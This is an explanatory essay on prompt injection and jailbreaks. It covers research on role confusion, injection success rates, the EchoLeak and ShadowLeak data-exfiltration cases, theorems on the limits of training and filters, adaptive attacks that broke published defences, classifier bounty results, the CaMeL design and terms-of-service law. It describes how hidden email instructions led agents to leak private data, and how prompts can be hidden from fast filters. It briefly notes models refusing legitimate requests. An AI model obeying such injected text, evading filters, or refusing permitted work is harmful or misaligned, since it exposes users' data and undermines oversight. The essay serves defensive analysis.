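A model can resist an injection because it has recognized that the text came from a web page, or because the wording resembles attacks in its training data. Most tests can't distinguish between these explanations, because the attack always comes from an untrusted source. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested them separately, using a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained on data in the style of Wallace and colleagues. They told the model to refuse certain requests, then added a sentence that lifted the restriction. The model correctly refused 99.8 percent of the time when that sentence was in the user's message, but it also refused 99.2 percent of the time when the sentence was in the system prompt, whose author was entitled to lift the restriction. The original GPT-3.5 refused 100 percent and 74 percent of the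 time, respectively. The training had apparently taught the model to react to the sentence wherever it appeared, and made it less sensitive to the source.

Wang and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on harmless examples only, so that it could not memorize attacks. The model learned other shortcuts. It treated some kinds of task as instructions regardless of which role they came from, and it gave special weight to the text nearest the beginning. In one test, adding a few bland sentences before the main instruction in the system prompt cut the success rate from 100 percent to below 50 percent. More varied training data reduced the model's reliance on each shortcut, but Wang and colleagues expected new ones to appear.

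Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the same failure in the models' activations. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the markers from the activations. Because the words were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then marked user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. In four open models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76 to 88 percent that the text came from the user, and at most 20 percent that it came from a tool. The style of the text affected the activations much as a genuine marker did, and outweighed the marker when the two conflicted.

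This misattribution also predicted whether the injection succeeded. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send a file to an outsider, using the same command each time but changing the text around it. The success rate rose from 2 percent among the attempts where the command registered least as the user's to 70 percent among those where it registered most strongly. Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. A probe cannot establish that, because other features of the activations may still carry the marker, and the four models had only 20 to 120 billion weights. But the experiment suggests that many injections succeed because the model misattributes the text, not because it attributes the text correctly and obeys anyway.

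Edelman and colleagues tested a wider set of models and found more varied results. Some models relied mainly on a passage's style and content, and others on its layout, including text that merely resembled the template's markers. Injected text that imitated a user's message in both respects fooled every model tested. The table shows the share of unwanted tasks that each model carried out in an office setting, first when the user openly asked for them and then when the request arrived in material returned by a tool.

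| Model | Asked by the user | Injected through a tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

The left-hand column shows how much refusal contributed. Claude Opus 5 declined most of these tasks no matter who asked, which also protected it against most of the injections. For the tasks it was willing to do, the source of the instruction made almost no difference. In a further test, Edelman and colleagues drew both the user's tasks and the injected ones from the same pool of everyday jobs, such as filing a note or forwarding a message, so the models had little reason to refuse. The injections then succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, against which they succeeded 72.5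 percent of the time. These experiments favoured the attacker because the injected text reached the model unaltered, whereas a real product might clean it first.

They also suggest why years of training have not fixed the problem. In ordinary conversations, the markers, style and layout all indicate the same speaker, so a model can score almost perfectly in training while relying on the wrong cue. When Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to resist text that sounded like the user, it remained vulnerable to text that imitated the layout.

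The closest equivalent to the database's separate channel is a change to the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) takes the list of numbers that initially represents each token in the model and rotates it by a fixed amount if the application has labelled the token as data. The same word therefore has one representation in an instruction and another in a document, and an outsider cannot make data look like an instruction by choosing different words. But the model still has to learn what the difference means, and the application has to know beforehand which text is data. The paper does not cover general-purpose chatbots, which would have to work out which text is data during the conversation.

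### What an agent adds

A stranger's instruction can do far more damage when the model is an agent. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identified three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent can read private data, it takes in content that an attacker can influence, and it can send information out. The attack fails if any one of these is missing. An email assistant can meet all three by itself, since its inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and it can reply.

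Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. The companies usually responded quickly by closing the outbound channel, which stops the theft but leaves the model just as likely to follow a stranger's instructions. Users can also recreate the danger by connecting tools from different suppliers, none of whom controls the combination. In one case, a single connector to the code-hosting site GitHub was enough, because it let an agent read public reports that anyone could file, read private code, and publish changes where others could see them.

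The three conditions apply to data theft, but an agent can do other damage without meeting all of them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. An agent with a wallet could lose its owner's money this way without reading any private documents.

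### EchoLeak

All three conditions were present in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office software. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. They called it EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that Copilot could read the emails and files that the employee using it could read. An outsider had no access to Copilot but could send the employee an email. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot's search could retrieve that email as relevant and place it in the context window beside the company's documents. Instructions in the email could then lead the model to include confidential details in its answer. The model could format them so that when the software displayed the answer, it sent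 a request containing those details to an outside server, without the employee clicking on anything.

Microsoft had put safeguards at several points, including controls on outside links and a classifier meant to catch injections, and the researchers got past each of them. Refusal training was of little use because Copilot is meant to gather details from internal files, and the same request from the employee would have been routine.

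Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral also describe changes that strip certain links and images from incoming content, and options that reportedly keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. These measures limit what content reaches the model and what data can leave, but they do not make the model better at telling whose instructions it is reading.

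*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that the product was in real use, not that the exploit had victims. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same assistant, fixed in July 2024, that could also expose a user's email but required the user to click a link.

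A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent search for sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside website. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the request might never have appeared in the records of the user's browser or employer. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

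## Can these weaknesses be removed, or only reduced?

The fixes for EchoLeak and ShadowLeak did not end prompt injection. In a December 2025 post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

People often call the weakness "inherent", which can mean three things, each requiring its own evidence. It can mean that the present architecture causes the weakness, in which case a different design could avoid it. It can also mean that no amount of training can remove the weakness, or that no filter around the model can catch every attack.

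The claim about architecture is largely right for prompt injection but explains little about jailbreaks. Developers chose to give models instructions and documents as one sequence of tokens, and they could change that either inside the model, as ASIDE does, or in the software around it. But a jailbreak comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would treat the pupil's request to the homework tutor as an instruction.

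### What training leaves behind

The best-known argument that training cannot finish the job comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a trained model as a mixture of two sources of text, a badly behaved one, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad source before anyone has typed anything. Training can make it tiny, but a prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model continuing the text s is drawing on the bad source are

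[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

If every further sentence of the prompt is more typical of the bad source than of the good one, the second factor grows exponentially and eventually outweighs any α above zero. Let β be the least that an average sentence from the bad source adds to the logarithm of that factor. The theorem then guarantees that some prompt of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences will bring the model's behaviour, on a scale from −1 to +1, to within ε of a level that the bad source never rises above.

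Because the formula uses the logarithm of 1/α, making the bad source rarer adds little to the length of the prompt an attacker needs. For models in Meta's Llama family, and for traits such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With values of 18 and 5, and ε at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of 4.3 sentences. Making the bad source a thousand times rarer raises that only to 5.7. A protective system prompt helps more, because the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to its length. Training may also help attackers. In a rough comparison, β was five times larger in a chat model than in a model without such training, which suggests that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

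How much this proves depends on the assumptions. Any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, so treating the model as a mixture assumes very little. The much stronger assumptions are that the two parts stay distinguishable however long the text becomes, and that the bad part stays bad after every possible prompt. A model that breaks off a harmful answer and refuses, as Qi and colleagues trained theirs to do, may not contain such a part. Wolf and colleagues could not extract one from a real model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. With its help, they made Llama 2 13B Chat disagreeable in about three sentences.

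The theorem also applies only to a model on its own, without a filter to screen prompts or a company monitoring accounts. It proves that a suitable prompt exists, but not that an outsider could find it quickly or that the resulting answer would be accurate enough to use.

### Prompts that a fast filter cannot recognize

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) makes the corresponding argument about filters. Its main tool is the time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message that is quick to do but takes a set amount of computing to undo. Adding more machines doesn't speed up the opening, because each step needs the result of the one before.

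In the proof, an attacker hides such a puzzle in ordinary language. A program that writes innocent prompts chooses much of its wording at random. The attacker can use the digits of a locked puzzle to choose the wording instead, and since the digits look random, the prompt looks like any other. A model built for the purpose recovers the digits, takes the time to solve the puzzle and follows the harmful instruction inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which depends on certain calculations being difficult enough.

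So there are models that no fast prompt filter can protect. The theorem doesn't show that any commercial model is one of them, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They answer that contrived weaknesses tend to become real, and cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that seemed like a theoretical edge case until a thief used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million.

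The same gap has already appeared in a more ordinary form, with encoded requests that GPT-4 could read and GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from the requests it couldn't understand, but a small filter in front of a strong model can let through a request that the filter can't understand and the model can.

The assumption that filters are faster than models is realistic, since few companies would pay to run every request through a second model of the same size. But the result covers only filters that run outside the model and have no access to its internal workings. Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that check the model's answer, which applies even to filters slower than the model. It concerns answers whose harm is hard to judge, and their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. Instructions for making a weapon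 are usually easier to recognize as harmful.

Neither theorem shows how hard an attack is. An imperfect defense might take an expert a month to break or a child a minute, and only measurement can distinguish these cases.

### Published defences against attackers who adapt

Many published tests overstate how well defences work. Researchers typically propose a defence, test it against a fixed set of old attacks and report that almost none succeed. A real attacker finds out how the defence works and changes the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences this way, using automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

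The table gives the share of test cases in which their automated attacks succeeded against 11 of the defences.

| Defence | Approach | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks or repeats the trusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
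| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1 percent of the older fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2 percent. The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, tries to detect text that diverts a model from its task, so it was measured differently. The attackers got past it every time while making the model do their task with over 80 percent accuracy.

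Nasr and colleagues compared human participants with automated search on a subset of scenarios. The participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them, while automated search succeeded in 69 percent.

These results are stronger evidence that the original evaluations were unreliable than they are of which defence is best. The benchmarks differed from one defence to the next, so PIGuard's 71 percent does not make it the best of the filters. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, a confidence score after each try, which a commercial service need not reveal. They set out to test whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it took. They still recommend filters as a limited part of a defence, because filters are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

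### What it costs to get past the best filters

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on effort. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one filter that checks the user's input and another that checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it at any token. To train the filters, the developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates training examples from the list, and the developers vary them by translating, paraphrasing and adding known jailbreaks. Training on the permitted kinds helps the filters let ordinary chemistry homework through.

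Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

That prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, trained to block information on chemical weapons, refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts that it had not seen in training, while the model without filters refused 14 percent. It increased the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. The 3,000 hours and the small increase in refusals come from different systems, although people often quote them together.

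A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing had broken the two-filter design, partly because a filter that reads only the answer can miss harm that is obvious when the question and answer are read together. They replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads both. To save money, they then put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final system, this check is a probe that reads the guarded model's activations, which the model computes anyway, and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic on to the full classifier. Because the probe uses the model's activations, the theorem by Ball and colleagues does not cover it.

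The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The filters' cost is shown relative to the old design.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
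| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system certainly uses less computation. The gain in strength is less certain than it looks in the table, because it is judged from a single jailbreak. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but they would produce one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one success came after 30 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme got answers to all eight questions. But specialists outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers, using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues call substantial effort.

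A jailbreak that gets past the filters may also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied the disguises from two attacks, which hide both the request and the answer, to a test of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and to 32.3 percent with the other. An attacker who needs correct instructions and can't check them gets less from such a jailbreak than its success rate implies.

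Outside testers at Britain's AI Security Institute have seen the same rise in the effort a jailbreak takes. In December 2025 the institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. For requests about biological misuse, however, its experts needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later, roughly a fortyfold increase. Seven hours would deter most people who are just curious, but not a determined group. The figure also applies to the most heavily guarded subject, and companies put less effort into preventing milder problems such as rudeness.

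### The newest models

By late 2026 the models themselves had also become harder to jailbreak. Before any filter acted, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Claims of quick success also need checking. A researcher announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 soon after its release. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined the examples and found that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the case shows why a screenshot is poor evidence of whether a jailbreak worked.

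Filters have also become less of a nuisance to ordinary users. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with safeguards that Anthropic calls equally robust. When a filter blocks a request about biology or cybersecurity, an older Claude model answers instead, and organizations that pass a verification programme can use a version with fewer restrictions. False alarms therefore disrupt users less, which lets Anthropic use stricter filters. The gains are uneven, however. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

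How often prompt injection succeeds depends heavily on what the model is doing. Digital Applied (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Fable 5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. In tests with 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41 percent of the time when Fable 5 worked as a coding agent, against 2.09 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had few failures in OpenAI's tests when the injection came through the chat, but more when it came through tools and outside content, which is the route an outsider would use.

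A rate below 1 percent is far lower than Edelman and colleagues found when they injected everyday office tasks, which nearly always succeeded. The results probably differ because a model can stop a harmful-looking injected task either by detecting where it came from or by refusing the task itself, but can stop an everyday task only by detecting where it came from.

### Why stopping 99 percent of attempts is not enough

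Suppose that a defence stops 99 percent of attempts and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 63 percent for n = 100, as with the homework tutor, and 95 percent for n = 300. A defence ten times as good, which stops 99.9 percent, holds out ten times as long, and the attacker reaches 95 percent after about 3,000 attempts. A program can make that many in a day if nothing slows it down.

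Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula can be wrong in both directions. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 79 percent at the eighth attempt. In the tests it was only 78.6 percent by the 200th, and 57.1 percent with safeguards on. The attacks evidently worked almost at once in some scenarios and never in others, where repeating them made no difference. In a coding environment, the same kind of attack failed in all 200 attempts.

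The formula underestimates an attacker's chance of success when the attacker learns from each failure, because the chance then rises with each attempt. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks of this kind to overcome defences that had near-perfect scores. Developers can make learning harder by revealing less, for instance by returning the same generic refusal whichever safeguard stopped the request.

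Account bans limit n. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time and the company bans the account after 5 percent of the failures. The chance of succeeding before the ban is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

so an account that would eventually have succeeded now does so about one time in six. The attacker needs about 17 accounts to reach a 95 percent chance overall, and each may require a new phone number, payment card or identity check. Companies can also lower the chance of success for accounts they distrust. OpenAI says it has trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high risk.

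Bans do much less against indirect injection. An attacker who plants an instruction in an email doesn't need an account with the victim's AI company, and can practise on a private copy of the same assistant before sending anything. Sending one message to 300 employees gives the attacker 300 attempts, though these are hardly independent because the text and the assistant are the same each time.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

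In its March 2026 guidance, as the security vendor Penligent summarizes it, OpenAI agrees with David C that developers should limit the damage a successful injection can do. The simplest way is to remove one of Willison's three conditions for data theft, for example by preventing an agent that reads outside email from sending anything out.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps all three conditions but controls how they combine. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan for carrying it out, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, records where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every action.

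Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a plumber's address in an email and send the plumber a floor plan. The privileged model writes three steps: open the email, extract the address, and send the floor plan there. If the email also contains a hidden instruction to send the user's bank statements, the assistant doesn't send them, because the plan has no such step and the quarantined model, which reads the email, can't send anything. The attacker could still get the quarantined model to return a false address. But the software records that the address came from an outsider's email, and a rule can make it ask the user before sending a private file there.

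This protection doesn't depend on recognizing the attack, so rewording the injection doesn't help the attacker. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts it with a sandbox, which restricts what a program may do in general. If a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can use it to send out confidential data, whereas CaMeL checks each message based on where its contents came from.

In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks for agents, CaMeL stopped nearly all injections. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that it completed 77 percent of the tasks, against 84 percent for an undefended agent. The drop in completed tasks is likely to be larger when a user wants the assistant to use its judgement. Nobody can write the full plan for "deal with this morning's messages" before reading the messages, and letting the messages shape the plan gives their senders some influence over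 it again. Someone also has to write the rules, and strict rules will produce so many confirmation requests that the user starts approving them by reflex.

The guarantee also has gaps. CaMeL's plans are programs in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that features inherited from Python, such as its error handling, make it hard to prove where information can flow. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security. CaMeL also controls actions but doesn't check whether what the quarantined model writes is true. The instruction on a web page to end a summary with "marmalade" could still work, and so could an instruction to leave out a product's safety recall, because neither requires a forbidden action.

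## What do the terms of service forbid, and can a company enforce them?

Because no filter or design stops every attack, companies also forbid attacks in their terms of service. A user who breaks those terms breaches a contract with the company, which is not by itself a crime, but what the user does with the resulting text may be a crime. It is a separate question when a breach also counts as unauthorized access under the CFAA, the main US hacking law. The question matters because the CFAA is primarily a criminal statute, as the Texas litigator Boulette explains in *Terms of Service* (2023).

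### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and *Usage policies* (2026) set the rules for individual ChatGPT users. The current version of the *Usage policies* took effect on 20 November 2026. For Claude, the rules are in Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and its *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to 12 November 2026. Both companies' general terms require users to follow the usage policy.

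| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" | Users may not "intentionally bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails" |
| Reverse engineering | Users may not try to "discover the source code or underlying components of our Services" | Users may not "reduce our Services to human-readable form" |
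| Testing | No "unsolicited safety testing" | No jailbreaking "without prior authorization" |
| Minimum age | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | 18 |

Anthropic's policy gives jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples of what it forbids. The ban covers only intentional bypassing, and Anthropic adds that running into a block does not by itself mean a user has broken the rules. OpenAI's clauses don't mention intent. Both companies ban reverse engineering except where the law doesn't allow such a ban.

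Neither company's list of prohibitions mentions system prompts. OpenAI does forbid attempts to "extract protected reasoning" by circumventing safeguards, but that seems to refer to a model's chain of thought. To object to prompt extraction, either company would have to rely on broader wording, such as "underlying components" or "restrictions". The system prompt also often belongs to an operator that has built a product on someone else's model, in which case the operator's own terms matter more.

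OpenAI and Anthropic both allow exceptions. OpenAI may approve an otherwise prohibited use for a particular partner, but only for that partner and that use, under the conditions attached. Anthropic can authorize jailbreaking in advance. Its verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences adjust the safeguards but don't permit members to bypass those that remain. A security researcher in one of these programmes may still need separate authorization to test the remaining safeguards.

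### Suing the pupil

The pupil who got a homework tutor to give away an answer by turning the exercise into a story could face a contract claim. To win, the tutor's operator would have to show that the pupil agreed to its terms and broke them. To recover more than a token sum, it would also have to prove a loss.

American courts require little proof that a user agreed to the terms of service. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025), a law review article by a Princeton computer scientist and a Stanford law professor, explains that most courts bind users who had reasonable notice of the terms through a conspicuous link. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explained that courts enforce terms a user accepts by clicking "I agree", but not terms that are only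 posted on a site the user browses. A sign-in page with a nearby notice that signing in means accepting the terms falls between these two. When Henderson and Lemley looked, Claude required new users to accept its terms, while ChatGPT used a sign-in notice.

It is harder for a company to show that someone agreed to a contract if they used its service without an account. In October 2024 anyone could use a version of ChatGPT without logging in. Under OpenAI's terms, using the service counts as agreeing to them, but a court may disagree. In January 2024 a federal court in northern California rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts from Facebook and Instagram, because Bright Data could reach those posts without logging in. A company whose chatbot displays its terms prominently to every visitor would have a better case than Meta did.

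The pupil's age is another problem for the operator. California law governs OpenAI's terms, for example, and generally lets people under 18 cancel their contracts. A parent's permission satisfies OpenAI's age rule, but doesn't necessarily remove the right to cancel.

The pupil may have agreed only to the tutor's terms and have no contract with the company that supplies the model. Anthropic writes that its usage policy applies to everyone who submits inputs, including people who use other companies' products built on Claude, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it.

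If there is a contract, the breach is usually easier to show. The pupil used a story to get around a restriction, and a usage policy like OpenAI's, which also forbids academic dishonesty, would cover the homework even without the trick. A breach is less clear when a user gets past refusal training by rephrasing a question or arguing with the model, which people do without thinking of it as an attack. Whether the model answers or refuses is also a poor guide to whether the user broke the terms. Henderson and Lemley found that models readily gave medical, financial and legal advice that their developers' terms prohibited.

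### Why damages are hard to prove

Contract damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If the pupil had kept the promise, the operator would have earned the same subscription fee and run the model for about as long. The pupil now has a worked answer that the operator didn't want to supply, but the operator hasn't lost anything it could have sold.

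A company also cannot easily claim that the user took its property. OpenAI assigns the user whatever rights it has in an answer. Anthropic does so only if the user complies with the terms, so a jailbreaker may not receive those rights, but this matters little if an answer written by a model has no copyright. Henderson and Lemley expect damages for misuse of outputs to be hard to determine. They point to *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), in which a federal judge in California found that the owner of Twitter could not show an injury from the copying of public posts, because it held only a licence to them.

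Some breaches do cause a loss. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group that uses ChatGPT for a disinformation campaign, and national news outlets then blame OpenAI in their headlines. OpenAI could also point to the staff time it spent investigating. But it would still have to show how much business it lost because of this group's breach, and then find someone able to pay.

Anthropic's consumer terms also require individual users to cover losses and legal costs arising from a breach, as far as the law allows. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organizations, and only for third-party claims. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once warned users whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". It has since removed the passage. Henderson and Lemley thought copyright law would have been an obstacle to a suit based on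 it, for reasons that also affect other terms.

The procedure also discourages small claims. Under OpenAI's terms, the company and an individual user must first try to settle a dispute informally for up to 60 days, then take it to private arbitration, unless the claim fits a small claims court or the user has opted out. An arbitrator's award would not set a precedent for courts. The terms let OpenAI go straight to court for an injunction, an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services". That could help against someone who keeps returning under new names, but for most users it is simpler for OpenAI to close the account.

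### Closing the account

A company can suspend a user without going to court or proving a loss. OpenAI reserves the right to do so if a user breaches its terms, if the law requires it, or if someone's use could cause risk or harm. Under the last ground, OpenAI doesn't have to establish that a jailbreak took place. Anthropic can warn a user or slow the account down before suspending it, and it forbids banned users from returning through another account. Users of either service can appeal. Payments to OpenAI are generally non-refundable, so a suspended subscriber may also lose money.

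Companies enforce these rules with automated systems and human review, as Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists attempts to circumvent safeguards among the conduct the company may prohibit, so a user can lose their account even if the jailbreak fails. Flagged conversations may also help a company improve its defences, and Anthropic may train on them even if the user has opted out of having their chats used for training.

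Companies are known to close accounts, but how often they do so for jailbreaking alone is less well documented. In 2025 Henderson and Lemley knew of account suspensions, but of no model developer that had sought money or an injunction for a breach of its use restrictions. They cite reports from 2024 in which OpenAI described disrupting covert influence operations, including an Iranian one. Those cases show that OpenAI acts against misuse, but they may not have involved jailbreaking, since a propagandist can get a model to write a plausible social media post without it.

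Whether a company reports something to the authorities likewise depends more on the content than on the method. OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Anthropic reports it to the relevant authorities, along with cases where a child may be at imminent risk. Neither company's usage policy commits it to reporting a jailbreak as such.

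### Can a company control text it does not own?

Closing an account ends a user's access but doesn't take back the text the model has already generated, and many terms try to restrict what people do with that text. Henderson and Lemley call these restrictions a mirage, at least under American law, and their argument starts with what an AI company owns.

Software companies usually enforce a licence through copyright, because the customer needs permission to copy the program and the company grants it on conditions. But the US Copyright Office requires a human author for copyright. In guidance from March 2023, it compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist and concluded that when the machine determines how to carry them out, the result has no human author. If anyone has a copyright claim to part of a model's answer, it is more likely to be the user than the company.

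Henderson and Lemley think the model's weights probably lack copyright too, because an automated training process sets the individual numbers and they are purely functional. Copyright does protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. They seem right about how developers make weights, but their article cites no court decision on the point.

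Without copyright, a company has to rely on contract, which is a matter of state law. Section 301 of the federal Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and it can do so even when the material has no copyright protection. Otherwise a company could use its terms to recreate a monopoly that Congress had decided not to grant. To avoid preemption, a claim generally needs an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

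Federal appeals courts disagree on whether a contractual promise counts as an extra element. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a ban on commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only its parties. Many courts follow it. The Second Circuit took the opposite approach in 2022, in a suit by Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics but didn't own them. Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The court affirmed the dismissal of the suit because Genius was in effect using its contract claim to control copying, which copyright law already covers.

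In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, Judge William Alsup went further and asked whether the terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. He held that X could not use the terms to exclude people from public posts it didn't own, override the right of fair use, or restrict material that Congress had left free. Other courts need not follow one trial judge's reasoning, but it fits AI outputs closely.

### Competitors and harmful uses

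Henderson and Lemley expect preemption to most threaten bans on using a model's answers to train a rival. These bans concern copying and building on text that the company doesn't own, much like the claim Genius lost. They also restrict competition. California voids most agreements not to compete, but a court would first have to decide that a clause about training data is such an agreement.

Terms against harmful use are more likely to be enforceable. A ban on impersonating real people protects privacy, and a ban on writing malicious code protects public safety, so a court could find that either one has the extra element that a copyright claim lacks. Judge Alsup accepted that his objection does not apply to state privacy laws. Henderson and Lemley would let such terms stand unless a company uses them to disguise a commercial restriction.

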